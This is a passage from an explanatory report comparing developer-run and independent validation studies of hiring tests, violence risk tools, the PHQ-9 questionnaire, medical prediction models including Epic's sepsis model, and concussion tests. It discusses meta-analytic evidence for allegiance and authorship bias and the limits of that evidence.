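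Kepes and colleagues later applied several methods, including selection models, to data on job interviews from a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues. They found only limited evidence of publication bias (Social Science Space, 2012). But when they split the structured interviews by source, the mean observed correlation was .34 in journal articles and .19 elsewhere, compared with .27 overall. A collection of studies can look nearly unbiased as a whole and still contain two groups with very different results. An analyst who has vendors' and outsiders' studies of the same test should therefore compare the two groups directly, even if the combined funnel plot looks symmetrical.

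The best evidence that missing studies do little harm comes from *Revisiting the file drawer problem in meta-analysis* by Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues (2012). They compared 1,002 correlations from published articles with 1,224 from doctoral dissertations and found nearly identical averages, .2270 and .2279. In a larger set of 20,860 correlations from dissertations, about half were not significant. They concluded that missing studies don't inflate the results of meta-analyses and are a much smaller threat than researchers believe.

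That conclusion is hard to apply to test manuals. Dalton and colleagues used correlation matrices, which list the correlation between every pair of variables in a study. Most researchers have no stake in most of those numbers, and an author who prints the whole table can't easily leave out the disappointing ones. The publisher of a manual cares most about the correlation between the test and job performance, and can decide study by study whether to print it. Vendor B's rule is direct evidence of how a publisher may make that choice, and averages from journals and dissertations can't outweigh it.

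### Vendors of AI hiring tools

Funnel plots require reported correlations, and outsiders often have fewer of these for newer hiring products. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined what 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments had publicly disclosed about how they built and validated their products. An outsider relying on these disclosures can't distinguish a vendor that never ran a validation study from one that ran several and kept the results private.

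New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of an independent bias audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but doesn't have to check whether it predicts job performance. A tool that chose applicants at random could do well in such an audit. Compliance is also doubtful. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that auditors from the Comptroller's office had found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies in which the city's enforcement agency had found one problem.

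Outsiders can check some things about a test without the vendor's files. Rhea and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction in AI Hiring*, tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a job applicant's personality from a résumé or social media profile. They changed details that should make no difference and compared the scores. Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or as plain text. They concluded that neither product was stable enough to count as a valid test. Unstable scores limit how well a test can predict anything, so an outsider can use this approach to refute a claim of validity without data on job performance. Confirming such a claim still requires records of how hired applicants performed, which belong to employers and vendors.

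## Do violence risk tools predict better in studies by their own authors?

Outside researchers can check a violence risk tool more easily than a hiring test, because they can sometimes get the police, court or hospital records that show who went on to offend. Most widely used tools therefore have more validation studies by outsiders than by their authors, and reviewers can compare the two sets of studies.

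The answer affects many people. Fazel, Singh and colleagues report in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012) that 23 of the 32 American states with parole in 2004 had used risk tools in parole decisions.

The tools come in two main kinds. With an actuarial tool, the assessor scores a person on a fixed list of weighted factors, adds up the points and looks up the total in a table that gives a probability of reoffending. Examples include the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and two tools for sex offenders, the Static-99 and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG). With structured professional judgement (also called structured clinical judgement), the assessor works through a list of factors but then decides whether the person's overall risk is low, moderate or high. The HCR-20, a list of 20 historical, clinical and risk management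 factors, is one such tool.

### Three actuarial tools

Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, pooled studies of the VRAG, the SORAG and the Static-99. The average correlation between scores and reoffending was .31. It was .37 in studies by a tool's own authors and .28 in studies by independent researchers, a statistically significant difference. If 31% of people reoffend, the rate in a larger collection of studies that another team assembled later, these correlations correspond to AUCs of about .73 and .67. Given 100 pairs, each with one person who reoffended and one who did not, a tool would score the reoffender higher in about six more of them in its authors' studies than in independent ones.

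Shrinkage could account for some of this, since a tool's authors usually publish the results from the development sample. Blair and colleagues repeated the comparison without the initial validation studies, and the gap was still significant. This may not have fully removed the problem, because authors can also publish later follow-ups of the development sample, which have the same flaw.

Blair and colleagues found that no other study feature they examined was associated with higher or lower correlations. They had checked, for example, whether studies were prospective or retrospective, in case the tools' authors had run better ones. Lilienfeld and Jones thought this was wise but inconclusive, since the authors' studies could have been better in ways that nobody recorded.

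*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) later pointed out two weaknesses in the comparison. It covered only published studies, so the gap could partly reflect what each group chose to publish. It also included studies with overlapping samples. For example, if a tool's authors published three follow-ups of the same 600 men, they would add three results to the meta-analysis from one sample. If those men's violence happened to be easy to predict, the average for studies by tthe tools' authors would be too high and look more certain than it was.

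Lilienfeld and Jones wanted to see the finding replicated before anyone relied on it. They quoted the psychologist David Lykken's principle that the more interesting a finding is, the less likely it is to replicate. They also suggested a way to narrow down the cause. If authors get better results because of how they score people, the gap should be larger for tools that leave more to the assessor's judgement. If it isn't, the cause is more likely to be how authors analyse and report their data.

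### Two reviews that found similar results

In the same year, Guy, a doctoral student at Simon Fraser University in Canada, reached a different conclusion. *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk* (Guy, 2008) collected 113 research reports containing 949 AUCs for structured judgement tools. According to Singh and colleagues, Guy found that studies by a tool's author or translator had similar AUCs to independent studies, for both actuarial and structured judgement tools. Two of Guy's three supervisors, Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart, co-wrote the HCR-20.

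Singh and colleagues objected that Guy had relied on overlapping confidence intervals, which don't show that two results are the same. For example, if studies by a tool's own authors had an average AUC of .75 (95% CI .71 to .79) and independent studies had an average of .69 (95% CI .65 to .73), the intervals would overlap, but a direct test of the difference would give a p-value of about .04. Guy could therefore have missed a real gap. The objection is correct, but it only makes Guy's result inconclusive and isn't evidence that a gap exists.

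Two years later Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey replied to Blair and colleagues in *Allegiance or Fidelity?* They had a direct interest in the answer because they had developed the VRAG and the SORAG. They re-analysed the research on those two tools, adding unpublished studies and leaving out overlapping samples, and found similar AUCs whether or not a tool's author had taken part. Their alternative explanation, the "fidelity" of the title, is that a tool predicts well when people use it as the manual prescribes.

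These changes were improvements, and the switch to AUCs may have mattered most. A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome depends partly on what share of people reoffend, whereas an AUC doesn't change with that rate in the same way. A tool with an AUC of .70 would have a correlation of about .28 in a group where 20% reoffend and about .35 in a group where 50% do. If the authors had followed people for longer or studied more dangerous people, that could explain most of the gap between .28 and .37, even if the tools ranked people equally well in both sets of studies.

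Harris, Rice and Quinsey covered only their own two tools and did not report a statistical test of the difference. They also combined published and unpublished work, so their result doesn't rule out a gap within the published studies, the ones courts and clinicians are most likely to read. They corrected real faults in the earlier analysis, but people with a stake in a result are more likely to look for faults when it goes against them.

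Singh and colleagues also complained that the AUC makes risk tools look better than they are and can't be used in a meta-regression, a regression in which each study is one data point. This is a weak argument about authorship, because a measure that inflates accuracy would inflate it in authors' and outsiders' studies alike. A year earlier, the same three researchers had written with Helen Doll, in the paper by Fazel and colleagues, that the field currently considered the AUC its "accuracy estimate of choice".

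### Nine tools and 104 samples

To test for an authorship effect across more tools, Singh and colleagues chose the nine that clinicians used most, according to surveys and earlier reviews. These included the three that Blair and colleagues had studied and two more actuarial tools: the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which predicts offending in general, and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a personality measure that assessors often use to judge risk. The other four were structured judgement tools: the HCR-20, the Sexual Violence Risk-20, the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA) and the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth.

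They searched for published and unpublished studies from 1966 to 2011. They left out studies of the samples that developers had used to calibrate the tools, and kept only the largest study when several covered the same people. These exclusions addressed both of their criticisms of Blair and colleagues.

To calculate a diagnostic odds ratio, the team needed to know how many people in each risk category had gone on to offend. Only 31 of the 251 eligible studies reported these counts in a usable form. The team requested them for another 164 studies and received them for 52. This gave them 83 studies with 104 samples, covering 30,165 people, 31% of whom offended over an average of four and a half years.

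Two-thirds of the eligible studies are therefore missing. Singh and colleagues could still estimate the tools' predictive accuracy in most of the missing samples, and the median was only slightly lower than in the samples they obtained, equivalent to an AUC of about .68 instead of .70. This suggests that the missing studies made little difference to the overall average. They could still matter for the authorship comparison, because the collection included so few studies by the tools' own authors that adding or losing two or three could change the result.

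In studies that one of the tool's authors helped write, the diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26), compared with 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in the other studies. Singh and colleagues described the tool authors' results as about twice as high, which is true of the odds ratios but doesn't mean that the tools made half as many mistakes.

To see what the two figures mean, take 1,000 people, of whom 310 will offend, and suppose that the tool rates half of those who won't offend as low risk. The rest follows from the odds ratios:

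| | Tool's author took part (6.22) | Other studies (3.08) |
|---|---|---|
| People rated low risk | 388 | 421 |
| Of these, how many offend | 43 (11%) | 76 (18%) |
| People rated moderate or high risk | 612 | 579 |
| Of these, how many offend | 267 (44%) | 234 (40%) |

This difference matters a great deal to a hospital that discharges everyone the tool rates as low risk. Based on the authors' own studies, the hospital would expect about one in nine of those patients to offend. If outsiders' results are the better guide, the true figure would be closer to one in six. The difference is much smaller among people rated as moderate or high risk. In both cases, most of them don't offend.

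By a standard approximation, the odds ratios convert to AUCs of about .76 for the authors' studies and .67 for the others. Blair and colleagues' correlations gave about .73 and .67. The two reviews share some studies, so they aren't fully independent, but their estimates for studies that didn't involve the tools' authors are very close.

### How firm is the doubling?

Only 12 of the 104 samples, from ten studies, came from a tool's own authors. The main comparison probably used 11 of those 12, because ten of the 104 samples lacked the data for it and the statistics Singh and colleagues published on the variation between results fit 11 authors' samples and 83 others. With so few authors' samples, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Singh and colleagues' meta-regression estimated that the odds ratio was about 2.3 times as high in authors' studies, but the margin of error runs from 1.1 times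 to more than four times.

About 82% of the variation in results across the 83 other samples was beyond what chance would produce, compared with none of the variation in the authors' results. The other samples' average odds ratio of 3.08 must include some tools and settings in which outsiders found odds ratios as high as the authors did. So it matters a lot whether authors and outsiders studied the same tools in the same settings.

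Tool authors and other researchers often studied different tools and different offences. None of the authors' samples involved the PCL-R or the LSI-R, which accounted for 32 of the 92 samples from everyone else. Three of the four SARA samples came from its authors, leaving only one outside sample for comparison. Three-quarters of the authors' samples measured only violent offending, compared with 42% of the others. Where a study reported several outcomes, Singh and colleagues chose the most common one, so a tool for predicting violence could be scored on how well it predicted offending of any kind.

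In their 2012 review, Fazel and colleagues examined the same nine tools but counted only the outcome that each tool was meant to predict. The four tools for violence had an odds ratio of 6.1 (confidence interval 4.6 to 8.1). This is almost identical to the 6.22 for authors' studies in the later paper, but tool authors can't have written most of the studies behind the 6.1, since they supplied only 8 of the 41 samples for these four tools in the 2013 collection. The reviews pooled their data in different ways, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But their similarity suggests that outsiders may get results nearly as good as the authors' when they use a violence tool to predict violence.

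The balance between actuarial and structured judgement tools also contributed. Half of the authors' samples used structured judgement, compared with 28% of the others, and structured judgement tools had higher odds ratios whoever studied them:

| Type of tool | Tool's author took part | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | 5.38 | 2.56 |
| Structured judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 |

If half of the other samples had also used structured judgement tools, their average would have been roughly 3.6 instead of 3.08, reducing the gap from about 2.0 times to 1.7 times. A gap remains within each type of tool, but neither gap is statistically significant, because each rests on at most six samples from the tools' own authors. The ideal comparison would be between studies of the same tool, but Singh and colleagues couldn't make it because no tool had more than three studies by its authors.

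In the table, the gap is slightly larger for actuarial tools, which leave less to the assessor's judgement, than for structured judgement tools. Lilienfeld and Jones would expect the opposite if authors' scoring were the cause. But the difference between the two gaps is far smaller than its margin of error, so it is still unclear whether scoring is the cause.

**Allowing for other features of the samples.** Singh and colleagues ran a meta-regression that took account of the type of offence, the proportion of white people in each sample and the average age. The p-value for authorship rose from .02 to .08, above the usual threshold for significance. But the estimated gap itself grew, from about 2.3 times to 2.8 times, so the higher p-value doesn't show that these features explained it. The estimate also became less certain, perhaps because some studies don't report ethnicity or age. The regression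 therefore counts somewhat against the idea that the type of offence explains the whole gap, though its estimate for the type of offence was too imprecise to settle the matter.

They also tested indicators of quality, such as whether the raters had been trained to use the tool. Authorship remained significant in each of these models. But the studies reported such training for only 37 of the 104 samples, and did not report how well the raters agreed for nearly half.

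Some of the descriptive figures in the paper can't be right. The average age is 32.1 across all the samples, but 33.4 in the authors' samples and 40.2 in the others, and an overall average can't be lower than both of its parts. The average follow-up is 53.7 months overall, 50.3 in the authors' samples and 97.4 in the others, but the others make up nearly nine-tenths of the collection, so the overall average should be much closer to 97.4. These may be mistakes in preparing the table that didn't affect the main analysis, but they make it hard to tell whether authors and outsiders studied people of similar ages for similar lengths of time.

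In their main analysis, Singh and colleagues grouped moderate ratings with high ones, comparing people rated low risk with everyone else. They also tried a second cut-off, grouping moderate ratings with low ones to compare people rated high risk with everyone else. With that cut-off, the estimated gap fell to about 1.4 times and was no longer significant (p = .31). It disappeared when they counted translators as authors too.

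Singh and colleagues preferred the first cut-off because clinicians mostly use the tools to identify people at higher risk. But the second is closer to a decision to keep somebody in prison or hospital because of a high rating, and there the study gives no clear evidence of an authorship effect. That the effect depends on the cut-off may also help explain why Guy, and Harris, Rice and Quinsey, found so little difference in AUCs. The AUC covers the whole ranking, so a gap mainly at the lower cut-off affects it less.

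**Journals and other reports.** Singh and colleagues based their conclusion that the effect was specific to studies in peer-reviewed journals on very little evidence. If true, it would be an important clue that authors send their good results to journals and leave the rest unpublished. But among dissertations, government reports and conference presentations, only two samples came from a tool's authors, both from conferences. Their odds ratio was 8.73, with a confidence interval from 2 to 37, compared with 3.07 for other researchers. The estimated gap was therefore larger outside the journals than inside them, and it fell short of statistical significance only because there was almost no data.

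Singh and colleagues report a regression result of −1.03 for these unpublished studies, which would mean that tool authors reported lower validity than other researchers. But the odds ratios of 8.73 and 3.07 imply a result of about +1.04, so either the minus sign is an error or the coding was reversed for that one analysis. In either case, the study doesn't show that the effect is limited to published studies.

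Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time counting the tools' translators as authors. The odds ratio for the author group fell from 6.22 to 4.45, compared with 3.04 for other studies, and the difference was no longer significant (p = .13). For the average to fall that far, the translators' own studies must have had an odds ratio somewhere between 3 and 4, close to the result for the other studies.

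This helps to reconcile the reviews, because Guy had counted translators together with authors, and Singh and colleagues also found no significant gap when they did the same. It also suggests that general attachment to a tool isn't enough to produce high results, since translators have a stake in the tool's success and many will have trained on it and taught it. But translators also differ from the original authors in that their version is used in a new country, with different courts and records, where it would probably predict somewhat less well.

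The evidence for an authorship effect is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Two reviews found one, and in the larger review tool authors reported better prediction than outsiders for both actuarial and structured judgement tools, and both in and outside journals. But the authors and outsiders in that review were often studying different tools and different offences, and two other reviews, which used AUCs, found no difference. Tool authors' figures may well be too optimistic for ordinary use, but the evidence that they are too high by a factor of two is poor.

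### No declarations in 25 studies

Singh and colleagues also checked whether authors had declared their interest. Of the 83 studies, ten had a designer of the tool as an author and another 15 had a translator. None of these 25 studies had a conflict of interest statement that mentioned this role. They appeared in 16 journals, six of which asked authors in their instructions to disclose financial or non-financial interests.

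This finding is much more secure than the one about validity, because it needs no statistical model or cut-off. It doesn't show that all 25 teams concealed something. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some may have made a declaration that the journal chose not to print. Ten of the 16 journals didn't ask for declarations in their instructions, although some of those may have asked when authors submitted a paper. Specialists would also recognise the developers' names, since anyone who uses the VRAG can find out who wrote it. A judge or parole board member is less likely to recognise them and needs the information more.

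Singh and colleagues wanted the same openness outside the journals. They argued that anyone choosing members for a clinical guideline panel should consider whether candidates have authored a risk tool, and that expert witnesses should disclose any connection with a tool they rely on in court.

### Leaving the authors' studies out

Lilienfeld and Jones recommended in 2008 that every meta-analysis of a psychological test record the investigators' allegiance and check whether it affected the results. Fazel and colleagues did not include allegiance among the ten study features they tested in 2012, but reported on it separately a year later. A more recent review excluded studies by the tools' own authors from its main estimate.

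In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (2023), Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals, covering 36 tools and 10,460 patients in 12 countries. Their main analysis pooled the 19 studies that were independent validations with at least 100 patients and tested a tool with at least three such validations. They cited the risk of authorship bias as a reason to give priority to independent work.

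For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs were:

| Tool | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten historical items of the HCR-20 | .72 | .65 to .79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | .69 | .65 to .72 |
| VRAG | .69 | .63 to .75 |
| Static-99 | .64 | .53 to .73 |

These figures are close to the .67 implied by the independent studies in both earlier reviews. At a reoffending rate of 31%, the VRAG's AUC of .69 would correspond to a correlation of about .31, between the .28 and the .37 that Blair and colleagues found. The Static-99 has the lowest figure, but its authors designed it to predict sexual reoffending, and not all the patients in these studies were sex offenders. Independent studies can produce low figures because they use a tool for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

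A review that excludes studies by a tool's own authors gives a better estimate of how the tool will perform for other people, but it can't measure an authorship effect because it has no author-led studies to compare with the independent ones. Ogonah and colleagues did summarise all 50 studies in a secondary analysis, where AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from .39 to .86, but they did not break these down by authorship.

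Even careful reviewers can have trouble deciding which studies are independent. Ogonah and colleagues count a 2003 Canadian study by Douglas and others among the independent validations of the HCR-20, version 2, although Kevin Douglas co-wrote that version. If this is a mistake, it makes almost no difference to the estimate. Some developers report ordinary results, and this study of 100 patients found an AUC of .70, close to the average of .69 for all nine studies of the tool.

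Strict rules about independence leave newer tools with very little evidence. Version 3 of the HCR-20 didn't have enough qualifying studies to be included in the meta-analysis, and six newer tools had no independent validation in these patients. A hospital that wants the latest version of a tool may have to rely on its developers' figures alone. The older version has better evidence, partly because outsiders have had more time to study it.

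Independent studies can be flawed too. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers analysed their data. Most reported only an AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk but not its calibration, which is how well its predicted probabilities match what happens. A tool that gave everyone twice their true probability of offending could still have an excellent AUC, and its overestimates could keep patients locked up for longer. If tool authors and outsiders both neglect calibration, comparing their AUCs can't show whether one group's tools exaggerate risk more than the other's.

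Only one of the 50 studies reported calibration, and it was a study of FoVOx, a tool for predicting violent crime after discharge from secure hospitals. Seena Fazel, the review's senior author and a co-author of the 2012 and 2013 papers, helped develop FoVOx. The review's criticism of the other tools is reasonable, because calibration matters for decisions about detention, but it also favours FoVOx. Fazel declared his role in developing FoVOx at the end of the paper, so readers can take it into account.

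## Does the pattern appear in other tests and prediction tools?

Outside hiring and forensic work, few reviewers have sorted validation studies by who ran them. Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017), in *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9*, did so for a depression questionnaire, and as far as they knew were the first to do so for a common mental disorder. Medical researchers have more often asked the related question of how well a risk model performs on data other than its developers' own. Several hospitals have also tested one commercial algorithm, so its seller's figures can be compared with theirs.

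### A depression questionnaire

The PHQ-9 asks patients about nine symptoms of depression. Doctors outside psychiatry use it widely to decide who needs a fuller assessment. Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams developed it with a grant from the drug company Pfizer. One scoring method is an algorithm based on the definition of major depression in DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual at the time. The other adds up the answers and counts a total of 10 or more as positive.

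In a validation study, patients fill in the questionnaire and also have a structured diagnostic interview, which determines whether they count as depressed. Sensitivity is the share of depressed patients whom the questionnaire flags, and specificity is the share of patients without depression whom it does not flag.

Manea and colleagues counted a study as allegiant if one of the three developers co-wrote it, if its authors acknowledged working with a developer, or if Pfizer paid for it. They also included work by a researcher who had earlier published with a developer. Their comparison therefore mixes authorship, money and personal ties. They put a Belgian study that acknowledged money from Pfizer Belgium in the independent group, which is inconsistent with their funding rule. This was one study of 20, so it probably made little difference.

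| Scoring method | Who ran the studies | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Allegiant | 7 | .77 | .94 | 64.4 (34.2 to 121.4) |
| Algorithm | Independent | 20 | .48 | .94 | 15.1 (11.0 to 20.5) |
| Total of 10 or more | Allegiant | 5 | .87 | .87 | 49.3 (25.7 to 94.5) |
| Total of 10 or more | Independent | 26 | .76 | .88 | 25.0 (14.8 to 42.1) |

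Nearly all of the gap is in sensitivity. A clinic using the algorithm would miss about a quarter of its depressed patients according to the allegiant studies, but just over half according to the independent ones. With the total score, the corresponding figures are about one in eight and one in four.

This counts against one innocent explanation, that independent researchers were stricter about what they called a positive result. Stricter scoring would have missed more depressed patients, but it would also have raised specificity by wrongly flagging fewer patients without depression, and specificity hardly differed.

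The difference was statistically significant for both scoring methods. Allegiance accounted for about half of the variation between studies that used the algorithm and about a fifth of the variation between those that used the total score. The second result does not separately confirm the first, because three of the five allegiant studies of the total score are also among the seven for the algorithm, and a fourth appears to use the same American patients.

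**Differences in method.** The reviewers rated every study on a standard quality checklist and found differences in both directions. Among the algorithm studies, the allegiant teams more often:

- used an appropriate translation (5 of 5, against 6 of 11 independent teams);
- held the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire (6 of 7, against 14 of 20);
- kept the interviewer from knowing the questionnaire score (6 of 7, against 12 of 20).

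Independent teams more often recruited consecutive or random patients (13 of 20, against 2 of 7). In the studies of the total score, they also more often kept whoever interpreted the questionnaire from knowing the interview result. A test tends to look better when whoever interprets either the questionnaire or the interview knows the result of the other.

The allegiant teams also nearly always used the SCID, an interview many researchers consider the best available criterion, while only about half of the independent teams did. If the PHQ-9 is a good test, it should agree better with a good interview than with a poor one.

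Manea and colleagues checked two of these explanations. They repeated the comparison using only studies in English or with an adequate translation, and then only studies that used the SCID. The allegiance effect remained statistically significant each time, for both scoring methods. They report p-values but not the size of the remaining gap, so it could have shrunk a good deal.

They thought the delay between questionnaire and interview was one of the more plausible explanations, since people can become depressed or recover in the meantime, but they didn't repeat the comparison for it. The delay can't explain the whole gap. If the algorithm had found 77% of depressed patients in the 14 independent studies that kept the delay to two weeks, and none in the other six, average sensitivity would still have been 54%, higher than the 48% that independent researchers found.

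The setting may matter too. The PHQ-9 tends to miss more depressed patients in hospitals, and independent researchers did more of their algorithm studies there. But for the total score, the allegiant studies were more often in hospitals, and their sensitivity was still higher. Several small differences could also add up, but seven studies are too few to separate them or to run the usual checks on publication bias, which need at least ten. Manea and colleagues suggest that developers may have been less likely to report results for the cut-off of 10 when the questionnaire did badly at it.

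They conclude that they can neither establish nor exclude an allegiance effect, by which they mean bias among the researchers. The pattern itself is clear, and in one respect the evidence is better than for violence risk tools, because all the studies examined the same questionnaire.

In *Psychometric properties of most commonly used screening and case finding tools*, a thesis that includes the PHQ-9 work, Voss found that depression questionnaires generally did worse at their standard cut-offs than in their original validation studies. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of developer involvement, because an original study may have helped to choose the cut-off, making some decline likely whoever runs the next study.

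### Medical risk models on new patients

A medical risk model is a formula that estimates a patient's probability of some outcome from facts such as age, blood pressure and test results. External validation means testing the finished model on data from a different source. Siontis and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, looked for external validations of 127 newly published models and recorded whether any of the original authors had taken part.

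They found at least one external validation for 32 models (25%), and at least one by entirely different authors for 22 (17%). The AUC usually fell, with a median change from the original study of −.05 overall, −.04 when the author lists overlapped and −.05 when they did not. It fell by at least .03 in 19 models and rose by that much in none.

So most of the fall came with the change of data, and the original authors' involvement made almost no difference. A gap of .01 between two medians from so few models is not evidence of an authorship effect, but it doesn't rule one out. Authors who test their own model in a second hospital and get a poor result may not publish it, and Siontis and colleagues could count only published results. The models that outsiders chose to test may also have differed from those that only their authors tested.

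Based on these figures, an outsider's later AUC is likely to be about .05 lower than the developer's original one, even if the developer would have found the same drop.

*Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* reports a smaller fall. It covered 101 models, 81 of which had no external validation. For the other 20, the c statistic, a version of the AUC for survival data, fell by a median of .029, with individual changes ranging from a gain of .044 to a loss of .290. But 22 of the 32 validations appeared in the same paper as the model, so the model's developers had usually chosen the patients used for validation. This might explain the small fall, or the performance of gastric cancer models might decline less in new patients.

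Researchers disagree about how much external validation is worth. The study by Siontis and colleagues drew a letter headed "External validation is only needed when prediction models are worth it", and a reply calling for more rigorous validation. The 2024 guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* criticises journals that refuse to publish a new model without an external validation, on the grounds that this encourages developers to run a meaningless one on a small or convenient sample. If the original dataset was large and representative, and the developers checked properly for overfitting, an immediate external validation might not be needed.

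A model's measured performance also depends on which patients are in the new data. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) describe the proper test sample as "different but related" to the original one. A model that easily separates 30-year-olds from 80-year-olds will have a lower AUC in a clinic where everyone is about 75, even if its formula is correct. Outsiders who test a model in a more uniform group will therefore report a lower AUC than its developers, even if neither side did anything wrong.

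### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

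Epic reported AUCs of .76 to .83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of .63 (95% CI .62 to .64) across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about one alert in eight was correct.

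Epic and the University of Michigan team had measured different things. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of government agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a senior member of the team, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two groups differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

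The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, that order can raise the score. The model then looks accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. A later Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before treatment began.

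In a statement quoted by Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said their threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about false alarms, but the .63 doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%.

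Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That figure is the study's count of flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. But the model flagged 6,971 stays in total, or about 38 for each of those patients.

Results at other hospitals have sometimes differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in external validations of the model's first version ranged from .47, slightly worse than chance, to .83, the top of Epic's own range. Some of this spread reflects differences between hospitals. In a nine-hospital study described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers thought such models might be most useful where patients are less severely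 ill and sepsis is rarer. Sepsis is hard to predict at a large university hospital like Michigan's.

A model can also help patients even if it doesn't rank them especially well. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose doctors could see the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who received usual care.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it started work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic said that this definition didn't exist when it developed the first model. That fits the dates of the first model's data, but Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.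 Hospitals can now retrain the model on their past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The outside team found AUCs of .82 at Michigan, .85 at Oregon Health & Science University, .90 at Emory and .92 at MetroHealth. Epic's own AUCs, from three sites, were .83 to .86, which was, if anything, slightly low. The old version, run silently alongside the new one on the same patients, had AUCs of .65 to .84.

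Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 paper, and Yasir Tarabichi had led the favourable MetroHealth study, so the team included people with opposite published findings about Epic's model. That makes the agreement with Epic's figures more convincing than if either side had reported it alone.

Still, the 2026 figures probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. Following Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from a patient's first hour if a basic blood count wasn't yet available. They therefore had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that time, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Doctors were also seeing the alerts, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that then count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. The team found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large distortion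 unlikely. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

Epic had the same commercial interest in both versions, but only the first version's figures looked much too high compared with outside results, so that interest alone can't produce such a gap. The definition of sepsis and the choice of inputs probably explain much of it. Epic made those choices, however, and it would be hard to check how it made them. Even its figures for the second version reached the outside team through two employees in an online meeting.

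### Concussion tests

For many widely used tests, reviewers have collected plenty of studies but have not compared developers' results with those of outsiders. One example is ImPACT, a computerised test that sports doctors use after a suspected concussion. Alsalaheen and Stockdale (2016), in *Validity of the Immediate Post Concussion Assessment and Cognitive Testing (ImPACT)*, reviewed 69 studies. They found good evidence that ImPACT scores agree with those of other cognitive tests, but sparse or inconclusive evidence on prediction and diagnosis. *A review of the validity of computerized neurocognitive assessment tools* also found mixed evidence, though ImPACT could distinguish concussed from uninjured people soon after an injury. Both reviews organise their conclusions by type of validity, so it remains unclear whether the developers' own studies were more favourable.

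NeuroFlex, a newer tool for testing the eye-movement and balance system, has too little research to compare developers' studies with independent ones. *Athletes' optimal brain care at risk* (2026) reports that a literature search found no independent peer-reviewed study showing that it works for concussion. Two studies, one of 100 elite rugby players and one of 108 young people, did not support it. The article isn't neutral, since it questions whether such tools should replace established cognitive tests, but the two studies it relies on used suitable comparison groups.

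### The gaps side by side

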